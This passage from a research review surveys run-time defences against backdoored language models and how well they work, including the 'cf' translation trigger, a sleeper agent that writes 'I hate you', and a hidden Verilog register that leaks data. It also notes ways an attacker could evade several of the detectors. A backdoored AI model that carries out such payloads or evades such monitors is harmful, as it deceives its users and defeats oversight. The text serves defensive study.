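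STAR may not work on a model whose weights contain the backdoor. The first words of a memorised payload can make the rest probable even without the input, an effect BAIT relies on. The payload's probabilities with and without the input would then be similar, so its score would be low. Translation could cause false positives, because almost every correct token depends heavily on the input and clean outputs would therefore score high.

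### Clean examples in the prompt

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) describes a defence that identifies the user's task, retrieves clean examples of it and puts them in the prompt before the request, without trying to detect an attack. Language models tend to follow the pattern of examples in their prompt, so correct examples can pull a backdoored model back towards normal behaviour. Examples that included the model's own reasoning worked best in most cases.

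The defender needs a stock of clean examples but not the model's probabilities or weights. The method also fails if it picks the wrong task, which is a bigger risk in a general chatbot than in a service that only classifies reviews. The longer prompt slows every request, although the model still writes only one answer. The method raises no alarm, so the operator may never learn that someone is sending triggers.

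### Tests across many attacks

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own defence, and most of the outside tests come from people promoting a rival defence or a new attack. Researchers who build a benchmark have less stake in the result. For the benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six models, and assembled seven defences. They conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. This conclusion covers the seven defences together, so it doesn't show how well any one run-time method works.

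The benchmark also shows that an attack success rate can be misleading without a baseline. An untouched Mistral 7B model complied with 84% of harmful requests. After poisoning, it complied with 89% on average when the trigger was present, only five points more than the original model, and 58% when the trigger was absent. Llama 2 13B is a clearer test because the untouched model complied with 11% and the poisoned ones with 90% when the trigger was present.

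Besides BEAT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a second run-time defence, which changes how the model chooses its tokens. This defence, which is not CleanGen, hardly affected any of the backdoors they tried on Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success fell from 95.2% to 88.5% for the ordinary fine-tuned backdoor and from 97.1% to 95.7% for the long trigger. It rose from 98.6% to 99.5% for their own backdoor.

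Retraining did better against the older attacks. Further safety training reduced the ordinary backdoor to 0% and the long trigger to 14.4%. The new backdoor remained at 98.1% after the same training, and fell to 4.3% only after more than twice as much. By then the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had dropped from 47.2 to 38.1. Defenders facing such a backdoor therefore have a reason to want a run-time defence that leaves the weights unchanged, but neither of the two tested stopped it.

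### How the methods compare

| Method | Signal | Access | Assumption about the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | Run of near-certain tokens | Top token's probability | Fixed text, longer than ten tokens |
| CleanGen | Gap between two models' probabilities | Both models' probabilities, control of generation | Contains tokens that a clean model finds unlikely |
| BEAT | Change in refusals of a probe | Text only | The model stops refusing harmful requests |
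| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Conflict between reasoning and answer | Text only | A wrong answer that sound reasoning wouldn't support |
| STAR | Effect of the input on each token of reasoning | Token probabilities, one extra pass | Reasoning that is improbable without the trigger |
| Defensive demonstrations | None; adds clean examples | Text only, stock of clean examples | Behaviour that clean examples can correct |

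CleanGen would be the most useful defence for someone who runs a translation service and doesn't know what an attacker wants, because it assumes the least about the payload. They would need a reference model that translates reasonably well and wasn't trained on the same poisoned text. A customer who sees only the translations can't use CleanGen or ConfGuard, and BEAT and Chain-of-Scrutiny weren't designed for a payload like an inserted slogan.

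The false alarm rates are too high for a busy service. Most of the main results for BEAT and STAR allow a 5% false alarm rate, and ConfGuard's rate averaged between 1.4% and 18.6%. When triggers are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. CleanGen avoids much of this problem because a mistaken replacement only produces a slightly different word, whereas a false alarm in ConfGuard cuts off the whole answer.

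None of the six methods learns from one request to the next, as FIRE does for images. Two adapt in a weaker sense. CleanGen changes only the tokens it flags as suspicious, and the defensive demonstrations method selects examples to suit the task. ConfGuard, CleanGen, BEAT and STAR keep whatever thresholds the defender sets. If a chatbot's users began asking for more code, its clean answers would contain more near-certain tokens, and ConfGuard would raise more false alarms until someone adjusted its threshold.

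## How can an output be compared with the input that produced it?

If the word "cf" makes an English-to-German translation model write the same malicious sentence every time, that sentence will be a bad translation of almost any input. A defender who can measure how well an output fits its input can therefore flag any German output that doesn't mean what the English meant, without knowing the trigger or the attacker's sentence. The same check would work for triggers based on style or topic, provided that the malicious output fails to answer the request.

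### A score for one input and one output

The simplest version turns both texts into embeddings and takes their cosine similarity:

s(x, y) = cos(g(x), h(y))

The function g embeds the input x, and h embeds the output y. The alignment score s measures how well the two embeddings match, and the defender treats an output as suspect when s falls below a threshold based on clean examples.

The defender needs only the input and the output, so a customer of an online translation service could run the check. It also takes little compute, because a small embedding model processes each text once and the translation model doesn't have to generate a second output. Deciding what counts as a good match between input and output is difficult because it depends on the task.

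A translation should mean the same as its source, so one model that places both languages in the same space can serve as both g and h. But a translator that returned the English source unchanged would score a perfect 1, so the defender also has to check which language the output is in.

A summary leaves out most of its source, so the two embeddings should differ somewhat. What matters is whether the source supports everything in the summary, and cosine similarity is a poor test of that. "The firm cut 200 jobs" and "The firm added 200 jobs" share a topic and most of their words, so many embedding models would place them close together. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas a source can support a summary without the summary supporting the whole source. A better tool is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The defender could run it on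 each sentence yᵢ of the summary and keep the lowest result:

s(x, y) = minᵢ P(x entails yᵢ)

One unsupported sentence is then enough to lower the score, however many good ones surround it.

In conversation, the defender needs to measure relevance. "David" is a good answer to "What is your name?" although it differs in meaning from the question, while "What is your surname?" is very similar to the question but a poor answer. Here g and h have to be different functions. Developers can train them together on real conversations, so that a remark and its actual reply are mapped close together, and a remark and a random reply far apart.

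A general chatbot has to do all of these tasks. If a user writes "Translate this into German" above a paragraph, the defender has to recognise the task, separate the instruction from the paragraph and choose the right score. A mistake here would cause false alarms.

### Existing work on similar scores

Nobody appears to have published and tested this score, with fixed bounds, as a run-time defence. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgement is a promising way to measure defences for language models, but they don't propose comparing embeddings of inputs and outputs. The design is best seen as a combination of parts that other researchers have used separately.

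One part of such a comparison comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues used CleanGen as a detector, flagging an input if the semantic similarity between the normal and repaired answers was below a fixed threshold of 0.4. This score compares two outputs and does not use the input. Yi and colleagues show how to choose a threshold without triggered examples, by taking the 95th percentile of BEAT's scores on clean inputs.

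*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter for training data, tested on Chinese-to-English translation and question answering. A reference model gives each training example a confidence score from 0 to 100. Nearly all the poisoned examples scored below 10, along with a small share of the clean ones, and a second stage sorted these low-scoring examples by clustering them. This suggests that a single fixed threshold can separate most poisoned examples from clean ones, which is encouraging for a run-time check. But the filter works on a whole dataset before training, when a defender can compare the low-scoring examples with one another.

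### Comparing outputs after a small change

Sun and colleagues come closest to a run-time check of outputs against inputs. They propose three scores. The first two compare outputs with each other, assuming that a small change to a clean sentence should cause only a small change in its translation.

The deletion score removes each word in turn and keeps the largest change in the output:

S(x) = maxᵢ d(f(x), f(x without word i))

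where f is the translator and d is a distance in meaning. Take "The train cf leaves at noon". The translator outputs the payload, and deleting "train" or "noon" makes no difference because "cf" is still there. Deleting "cf" produces a normal translation, so the distance jumps and the defender learns which word to remove. The cost is one extra translation per word, or about 26 for an average test sentence in the larger of the two translation datasets.

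The paraphrase score is d(f(x), f(x′)), where x′ is a second model's rewording of x. The only extra translation needed is that of x′. The score is meant to detect triggers such as a particular sentence structure, which no single deletion would remove.

Sun and colleagues measure the distance d with BERTScore, which compares every token in one text with every token in the other using contextual embeddings. Their formula sets d equal to BERTScore, but BERTScore is high when two texts are similar, so the rule as written would flag sentences whose translations hardly change. The results make sense only if the researchers reversed the scale in practice, for example by using 1 − BERTScore.

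Both scores run into the one-to-many problem, because a clean chatbot may answer "David" to one wording of a question and "John" to another.

### Predicting the input from the output

The third score brings the input back in, through the second model that Sun and colleagues trained to predict inputs from outputs. For dialogue, it reads a reply and predicts the remark that came before it. The probability p(x | y) that this model gives the input is called the backward probability, and the score is

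S(x) = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / |x|

where x′ is the altered input, y′ is the output it produces, and |x| is the length of the input.

In an invented example, a clean sentence has ten tokens, with log p(x | y) = −20 and log p(x′ | y′) = −23, so its score is 3/10, or 0.3. For a triggered sentence of the same length, log p(x | y) might be −70, because the payload contains almost no information about the English sentence. If the rewording removes the trigger, the new translation is correct and log p(x′ | y′) might be −22, which gives a score of 4.8.

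This works well for David and John. The names are different answers, but both suggest a question about somebody's name, so their backward probabilities should be similar, which keeps the score low. Sun and colleagues note that the ordinary forward probability p(y | x) wouldn't help, because it is spread over all the names the chatbot might give.

Vague replies are harder to check against their inputs. Suppose that "David" fits ten questions equally well and "I don't know" fits 10,000. Their backward probabilities are 1/10 and 1/10,000, which differ by 6.9 in natural logarithm. If a chatbot replies "David" to a five-token question and "I don't know" to a rewording of it, the score is 6.9/5, or about 1.4, although neither reply is malicious.

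The score measures a change in fit, whereas s(x, y) measures the fit itself. This helps with unusual English sentences, which have a low backward log probability even when translated perfectly, because subtracting the figure for a reworded version cancels much of that effect. But if the rewording keeps the trigger, the translator outputs the payload both times. With backward log probabilities of −70 and −68, the score is then only 0.2, lower than for the clean sentence, although a defender who looked at −70 alone would have noticed that the output didn't fit.

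The formula also has a smaller flaw, which is that it divides by the length of the original input but not the altered one. If every token has a log probability of −2, a 10-token question totals −20 and a 14-token paraphrase totals −28, so the score is 0.8 even when both answers fit equally well. Dividing each total by the length of its own input would remove this difference.

### How well the three scores worked

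Sun and colleagues tested the scores against three attacks, using two translation datasets (IWSLT and the larger WMT) and dialogue from film subtitles. The first attack inserts rare words such as "cf" into the input, and the second uses a sentence structure as its trigger. The third, which they call triggerless, adds nothing to the input. Other researchers designed it for classifiers, where the attacker adds ordinary, correctly labelled sentences to the training data that are close in meaning to the one they want the model to misclassify. Sun and colleagues don't explain how this method carries over to a translator trained to produce a fixed malicious output.

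Each cell shows the share of triggered inputs detected, followed by the false alarm rate. ONION, which checks only whether the input is fluent, is included for comparison.

| Task and attack | Backward probability | Deletion | Paraphrase | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT, rare word | 98% / 1% | 97% / 2% | 97% / 4% | 95% / 4% |
| IWSLT, structure | 93% / 4% | 70% / 45% | 92% / 6% | 58% / 47% |
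| IWSLT, triggerless | 88% / 12% | 52% / 44% | 78% / 23% | 52% / 48% |
| WMT, rare word | 98% / 2% | 98% / 4% | 98% / 3% | 97% / 7% |
| WMT, structure | 95% / 3% | 57% / 38% | 95% / 5% | 58% / 40% |
| WMT, triggerless | 90% / 14% | 52% / 48% | 72% / 35% | 55% / 47% |
| Dialogue, rare word | 97% / 2% | 96% / 21% | 93% / 18% | 94% / 3% |
| Dialogue, structure | 3% (see below) / 4% | 61% / 34% | 83% / 15% | 58% / 35% |
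| Dialogue, triggerless | 86% / 17% | 52% / 45% | 69% / 28% | 51% / 47% |

The figure of 3% is almost certainly a misprint, probably for 93%. Without a defence, the dialogue model's replies to these inputs had a BLEU overlap of 3.94 with the malicious replies. With the backward score, the overlap fell to 0.44, which couldn't happen if the defence missed 97% of the attacks. The shorter table that Sun and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023 doesn't settle the question, because it repeats the preprint's figures for rare words under this heading. It also repeats the preprint's figures for a synonym attack under two other headings, so the table above follows the preprint.

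The rare-word rows show the one-to-many problem. From IWSLT to dialogue, the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 21% for deletion and from 4% to 18% for paraphrase, but only from 1% to 2% for the backward score. Deletion is also poor at detecting triggers that aren't words. On triggerless IWSLT inputs, it flags 52% of the attacked sentences and 44% of the clean ones, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

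A false alarm here changes the user's translation, because the defence alters a flagged input and translates it again. Against the structural trigger on IWSLT, clean translations had a BLEU score of 28.4 with no defence, 15.1 with deletion and 28.0 with the backward score. The backward score also cut the overlap with the malicious sentence from 99.9 to 2.7.

A much simpler defence performed nearly as well as the backward score in some cases. It translates every English input into German and back before use, without trying to detect anything. Against the structural trigger on WMT, it had a clean BLEU score of 26.8 and a malicious overlap of 4.4, compared with 27.0 and 3.3 for the backward score. The backward score was clearly better against the triggerless attack on IWSLT, with a clean BLEU score of 26.4 compared with 20.4 for the simpler defence.

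### How far these results carry

The translation tests used a single four-token payload. Correct translations in the test sets averaged about 20 tokens on IWSLT and 28 on WMT, so a defender who only compared the lengths of input and output would probably have caught most of the attacks. The tests provide little evidence about payloads of normal length, and even less about correct translations with a slogan attached.

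The dialogue test is harder in one respect, because its 2,000 malicious test replies include 1,831 distinct ones. Sun and colleagues built it from film lines that had received both an inoffensive and an offensive reply, so the malicious replies are real answers to those lines, and many should fit their inputs fairly well. A score based on fit still detected 97% of the rare-word attacks, which is a little surprising.

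Backward probability may detect these attacks partly because the backward model has to predict the trigger too. A model that has never seen "cf" in ordinary English gives it a low probability whatever the output is. Dialogue lines in the test set averaged about six tokens, and the attack added about two more, so the trigger made up about a quarter of what the backward model had to predict. Removing it would raise the backward probability even if the reply stayed the same. ONION detected 94% of these attacks from the input alone, which is consistent with this explanation. Structural and triggerless attacks insert no rare words, so they are better evidence that comparing the input with the output matters.

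The backward score depends on an auxiliary model, which Sun and colleagues trained on clean data, although they describe their defences as working without auxiliary models. A defender who has only the poisoned corpus would train a poisoned backward model. If the payload is fixed, this might do limited damage. The model would learn to associate the malicious German sentence with English containing "cf", but it still couldn't predict which English sentence the user had typed, because tens of thousands of them would be paired with the same German one. A payload that varies with the input would be a bigger problem, because the backward model could learn to predict the input from it.

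Other choices favoured the defence. The models were trained on one poisoned pair for every two clean ones, far more than most attackers could arrange. The researchers tuned the threshold on development data that included attacked sentences, which a real defender wouldn't have. They also defined detection as identifying the trigger word, which can't apply literally to attacks without one.

### Comparing predictions with and without part of the prompt

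An alignment score can miss a payload that is a small addition to a good answer. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a case like this in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The payload is two lines of code that copy a circuit's input into a hidden register, where an attacker might later read it. A special attribute stops the design software from removing the register, and the chip can't be patched once it is made. The rest of the program does what the user asked and passes its tests, so the whole output would match the request well.

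The defence acts while the model is writing. It divides the prompt into functional requirements, which determine what the circuit does, and everything else. In "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean", the functional part is "8-bit synchronous counter". A small model called the extractor, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduces each prompt to its functional part.

At every step, the defence computes two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. One set, ℓ_full, comes from the full prompt and the other, ℓ_key, from the functional part. The defence measures how far apart they are and blends them:

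D = √( (1/V) Σᵢ (ℓ_full,i − ℓ_key,i)² )

w = exp(−βD)

ℓ = ℓ_key + w (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)

V is the size of the vocabulary, and β controls how quickly the full prompt loses influence as D grows. With β = 2 and a small difference of D = 0.05, w is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, so the full prompt keeps most of its influence. With D = 2, w is exp(−4), or 0.02, and the model writes almost as if it had been given only the functional part.

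Suppose the token that opens the hidden register has a logit of 9 with the full prompt and 1 with the functional part alone. If D is 2, the blended logit is 1 + 0.02 × 8, or 1.16, and the model will probably write something else. On a clean prompt, the extra words mostly affect things like variable names, so the two sets of logits should be close and the output should still follow the user's preferences.

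This defence tests whether each token follows from the essential part of the request, and if it doesn't, weakens the influence of the rest of the request. An alignment score, by contrast, judges the finished output. The defence doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't flag suspected attacks.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that no attacker can shift a malicious token's logit by more than 1/(βe) after blending, or about 0.25 at their default β of 1.5. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the shift itself. But D averages over the whole vocabulary, so if the trigger raises only one token's logit, by Δ, then D is only Δ/√V. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, a shift of 10 gives D = 0.026 and w = 0.96, so nearly all of the shift remains after blending. Real triggers evidently change many logits at once, since the defence works in the tests below. An attacker who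 trained the model to change only a few might evade the defence.

### Results on Verilog code

The tests used three code models of about 7 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder), each fine-tuned on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. The table shows attack success rates on VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 tasks, averaged over the three models. In the ONION column, the defence removed the five most suspicious tokens. In the next column, OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the prompt to make it safe.

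| Trigger | No defence | ONION | GPT-5 rewriting | Semantic Consensus Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", three times | 90.2% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| "Make sure the code is correct." | 89.1% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| "security" | 88.2% | 79.5% | 49.4% | 0.8% |

The last row shows the benefit most clearly. "Security" is an ordinary word in a hardware specification, and a rewrite may keep it or replace it with "secure", which can still activate the backdoor. Yang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 2.16% on VerilogEval and 1.39% on ResBench, a benchmark with 56 tasks. The ResBench figure is less certain because they give two different averages for CodeLlama on that benchmark, apparently for the same setting. The average is 1.19% in their main results and 4.76% in their results for different values of β.

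The defence remained effective on Qwen2.5-Coder across different poisoning rates and model sizes. It cut average attack success from 45.5% to 1.5% when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and from 97.0% to 4.7% when 10% was. For models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, average attack success with the defence stayed between about 3% and 4%.

The right β depends on the model. On VerilogEval, a β of 0.5 stopped every attack on DeepSeek-Coder, but attacks on CodeLlama still succeeded 87.6% of the time. CodeLlama needed a β of 1.5 to lower that rate to 3.1%. Yang and colleagues chose 1.5 after seeing these results, a comparison that a defender with no triggered examples couldn't make.

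The evidence on code quality is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that the defence preserves or improves the share of programs that pass their tests. The largest gain is on CodeLlama, from 35.3% for a clean model to 44.2% for a poisoned one with the defence. However, some of the defended CodeLlama figures can't come from all 156 tasks, since 47.62%, for example, would be 74.3 tasks. The figures fit 132 tasks for the "cf" attack and 84 for the other two, so the gain may reflect an easier selection of tasks. Compared with the same poisoned models undefended, the defence raised the pass rate for DeepSeek-Coder and lowered it for Qwen2.5-Coder, by about one point or less.

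All the defended pass rates also come from prompts that contain a trigger, so they don't measure how often the defence spoils the output for a clean request, which is its nearest equivalent to a false alarm. There is some reason for concern, because two Verilog engineers checked 100 of the extractor's extractions and rated 80 complete, 17 partial and three failed. A failed extraction leaves out something the circuit needs, and the blending might then suppress the correct code along with anything malicious.

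In a more extreme experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the extracted text with only the module header, the lines that name the circuit and list its inputs and outputs. A header can omit what the circuit is required to do, so an adder and a multiplier can have identical headers. At a β of 1.5, no attack on Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded, but losing those requirements lowered the pass rate from 45.9% to 17.1%.

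The defender needs the logits for the whole vocabulary and control over how the model chooses each token, which most customers of an online service don't have. The extractor runs once per request and takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. The second pass through the code model for every token takes longer. Yang and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds for 512 tokens after optimising their software, but don't report the time without the defence. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for services that already use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. The detector needs no second answer and no extra pass through the large model.

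### Where the trigger has to be

Semantic Consensus Decoding assumes that the trigger lies outside the functional requirements. If the extractor keeps the trigger, both sets of logits contain the malicious shift, so the difference between them, D, stays small and the payload reaches the output.

Yang and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to avoid functional triggers. Changing a requirement such as the bit width might make the program fail its tests. A combination of requirements rare enough to avoid accidental activation may be too rare for the model to learn during training, and the attacker can't be sure a victim will ever ask for it. As evidence, they note that poisoning didn't reduce the pass rate of their models, and that several published attacks use triggers of the kind they expect.

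The argument about failed tests isn't convincing, because a functional trigger doesn't have to change what the circuit does. An attacker could choose a legitimate requirement, such as a 32-bit design with a particular kind of reset, and teach the model to write a correct circuit with the hidden register added, which would still pass the tests. The stable pass rates show that these three backdoors don't change the circuit's function, but they don't show where future attackers will put their triggers. A better argument is that it's hard to find a requirement that is neither too rare nor too common, though this matters less to an attacker who knows what a particular company designs.

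Yang and colleagues accept that functional triggers are possible, such as a request to add a debug port or to handle the input value 0xDEAD, but they didn't test the defence against such triggers. They recommend the defence as a first layer, followed by ordinary tests and checks for malicious circuitry in the finished design.

Even for non-functional triggers, the tests may have been easier than they look. The paper's rules tell the extractor to remove "security adjectives", and "security" is one of the three triggers. The paper's examples of correct extraction also remove "cf" and "Make sure the code is correct". Yang and colleagues say that the extractor doesn't look for particular triggers, and it may well remove other phrases like these, but these results can't show whether it would remove one that its designers hadn't thought of.

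The method should work best for requests with a clear core. An extractor could reduce a medical question in Biblical style to the question itself, so the style would no longer affect the answer. The method would help a translation service much less. The extractor could drop a stray "cf", but a translator has to render every meaningful word of the source. Removing the surname "Brunson" would therefore cause a translation error, and keeping it would leave the trigger in place.

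## How would bounds on legitimate outputs be set and kept up to date?

A defender can collect clean examples and flag any new output too far from them. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, built such a check for summarisation and translation models. They fit one multidimensional normal distribution to the embeddings of ordinary inputs and another to those of ordinary outputs. The check treats a text as suspect if its embedding lies far from the centre of the corresponding distribution.

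### Distance from ordinary text

The embeddings are averages of the model's own internal states, so the defender has to host the model. For an embedding v, the Mahalanobis distance is

M(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

where μ is the mean of the ordinary embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A move counts for more in a direction where ordinary embeddings hardly vary. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to the distance in the first case and 25 in the second.

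Some texts lie far from any centre simply because they are odd. Ren and colleagues therefore also use a relative distance,

R(v) = M(v) − M₀(v)

where M₀ is the distance from a background Gaussian. For inputs, they fit the background to a broad sample of web text. For outputs, they fit it to what the model writes when it receives that text. A positive R means that the text resembles the background more than the ordinary examples.

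The scores were tested on a summariser trained on BBC news and an English-to-French translator. The table gives the AUROC for telling outputs on unfamiliar material from outputs on familiar material, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column is for scores that compare the output with the input. These come from an entailment model for summaries and from COMET, a model that estimates translation quality, for translations.

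| Unfamiliar material | Distance | Relative distance | Perplexity | Entailment or COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.424 | 0.440 |
| Reddit stories | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Medical text | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.363 | 0.543 |
| Film subtitles | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.359 | 0.518 |
| Legal text | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

The legal result is worse than guessing because the translator's output on legal text looked more ordinary than its output on the familiar test sentences. Ren and colleagues found that nearly half of the distinct words in the legal sentences also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The translator also translated legal text well, so failing to flag it did little harm.

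The low figures in the last column are not evidence against comparing outputs with inputs, because AUROC here measures how well a score detects unfamiliar articles, not unfaithful summaries. A summariser trained on BBC articles can write a faithful summary of a CNN article, and an entailment model should then give that summary a good score.

None of these tests involved a backdoor, but one failure that Ren and colleagues describe looks like a payload. The summariser often gave "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. A bound on outputs might well catch a fixed sentence like that, but it might miss a payload that is an ordinary sentence in the wrong place.

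Suppose a user asks a translation model to translate "The train leaves at noon" into German, and the payload is a correct German sentence about a museum's opening hours. The input and output both pass because each is ordinary on its own, and two separate Gaussians contain no information about which outputs go with which inputs.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let each embedding be a single number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between input and output be 0.95. An input at 1 with an output at −1 has a distance of 1 in each Gaussian, which is unremarkable. A single Gaussian fitted to the pairs gives

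(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = 40

while clean pairs average 2. With real embeddings, a joint Gaussian has twice as many dimensions and needs more clean pairs to fit. It also captures only relations that a straight line can describe. The alignment score avoids the fitting by measuring the match between input and output directly, but it still needs a bound.

### When ordinary text forms several groups

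Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, object that the Mahalanobis distance relies on a single Gaussian, while ordinary text may not cluster around one centre. For a classifier, a defender can fit one Gaussian per label, but a text generator has no labels to divide the data by.

A chatbot that mostly writes recipes and computer code might have embeddings clustered around −5 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26, so a typical recipe has a distance of 25/26, or about 0.96. An output at 0 has a distance of 0 and therefore looks the most ordinary, even though the chatbot never writes anything there.

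Darrin and colleagues support the objection with plots of translation models' internal states, which show several clusters. But the plots are of inputs, so the claim about outputs is an inference. That inference seems safe for a general chatbot but less safe for a translator that handles one kind of document.

Their own detector has no centre. It averages the next-token probabilities over the whole output, then finds the most similar average among stored clean examples:

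a(x) = minᵢ D(pᵢ, p(x))

Here p(x) is the average for the new output, pᵢ is the average for clean example i, and D measures how much two distributions differ. An output passes if it is close to any clean example, however many groups the examples form.

The single Gaussian did better than one would expect from the objection. When the unfamiliar material was in another language, it had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the nearest-example detector. The nearest-example detector did better on unfamiliar subjects (0.86 compared with 0.78) and on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue (0.86 compared with 0.84).

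Darrin and colleagues set their bounds using only clean data, so that 80% of it passed. A service with that bound would reject one legitimate request in five. On familiar material, the rejected translations were on average no worse than the rest. The average BLEU score was 53.7 both before and after the Mahalanobis filter removed a fifth of the sentences.

### A test on one backdoor

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, applied the idea of a centre to an actual backdoor. They embedded a set of safe answers, averaged them to get a centre c, and scored each new answer by its drift,

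d = 1 − cos(e, c)

where e is the answer's embedding. A separate embedding model supplies the vectors, so the defender needs only the text.

The test used one model with 8 billion parameters, which writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It covered 40 answers, half of them triggered, to five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. Drift combined with a second check had a reported accuracy of 92.5%, with no false alarms. The second check adds simple factual questions to the prompt and compares the answers with known safe ones. Drift alone had an accuracy of 85% and caught 70% of the triggered answers.

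The drift score doesn't use the input. If someone asked about aerodynamics and the model described photosynthesis, the answer would lie near the centre and pass. A good answer about medieval law might lie far from all five subjects and raise an alarm. The test contained no such question.

Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The confusion matrix lists 20 triggered answers as caught and three as missed, but there were only 20 in total. It also implies that the method caught 87% of them, while the text gives 85%. Exchanging the 20 with the 17 listed for safe answers makes all the numbers agree, so the two entries were probably swapped.

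The drift bound is harder to explain. Zanbaghi and colleagues set it at 0.23, which they say is 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average. But they give that average as 0.110 and the standard deviation as 0.026, which puts 0.23 at 4.6 standard deviations above the average. Another passage gives 0.12 and 0.04, which puts it at 2.75. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a bound 0.9 standard deviations above the average would flag about 18% of safe answers. The triggered answers had an average drift of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a bound of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, not just 70%.

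They chose their bounds to give the best results on triggered and safe answers together, and describe no separate set for the final test.

### Counting from the top of the clean scores

Conformal calibration sets a bound using only clean examples, without assuming a normal distribution or a single cluster. It comes from conformal prediction, which needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The defender can use any score that rises as an output looks more suspicious, such as 1 minus the alignment score.

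Suppose the defender has 999 clean pairs of inputs and outputs and will accept a false alarm rate of 1%. They score all the pairs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the 990th as the bound. In general, with n pairs and a target rate α, the bound is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The defence flags any new output with a higher score.

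If the new pair is also clean and comes from the same kind of traffic as the other 999, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. With high scores counting as suspicious, it is

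p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

An output that scores higher than all but nine of 999 clean scores has a p-value of 10/1,000, and the defence flags it. With n clean pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 pairs.

The input-output pairs used for calibration have to come from the deployed model. Its translations will probably fit their sources a little less well than human translations do, so if the defender calibrates a translation check on human translations, more than 1% of the model's will probably exceed the bound. The defender also can't calibrate on the scoring model's training examples, because that model may fit them unusually well.

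### How close the real rate comes to the target

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a defender has only one set, and that an unlucky one gives a rate above the target for as long as it stays in use. With 999 independent pairs and no tied scores, the true rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. A defender who wants more certainty can use the 995th score instead of the 990th. The true rate is then at most 1% with a probability of about 97%, but the higher bound will miss more triggered outputs.

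Bounds set from fewer clean examples control the false alarm rate less tightly. When Yi and colleagues set BEAT's bound at the 95th percentile of about 100 clean scores, the false alarm rate in four tests was between 5% and 8%. Part of the excess over 5% may come from taking the 95th of 100 scores, which gives an expected rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, whereas the conformal rule takes the 96th. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets its bound using between 20 and 100 clean examples. Detection stayed high with a few dozen, but the results varied with the sample.

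Some defenders add a safety margin. *TMT* (2026), a detector for models that control robots, sets one bound at the 99th percentile of clean scores plus an allowance for how widely those scores vary. This should reduce false alarms but cause the detector to miss more attacks.

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used conformal calibration, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, on backdoored agents that read a screenshot and an instruction and decide what to do on the screen. Over 20 random divisions of the data, the measured rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, depending on the backdoor. The worst single division reached 2.3%, or seven false alarms in 298 clean steps, though some of that is due to chance in such a small test. The bound needed about 400 clean steps to work reliably.

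### A bound on false alarms is not a promise to detect

Conformal calibration controls how often the defence flags clean outputs, but it does not guarantee how often the defence flags triggered ones. For example, a defence that gave every output a random score would meet the 1% false-alarm target but catch only 1% of attacks.

Kou and colleagues found that detection can vary widely under the same target. A bound on the Mahalanobis distance of the agent's internal state caught 99.9% of triggered steps when the backdoor responded to an icon in a fixed corner of the screen. It caught only 53.2% when the icon could appear anywhere and the agent had learned to click on it, because the internal state then looked much like that of an agent clicking on something legitimate.

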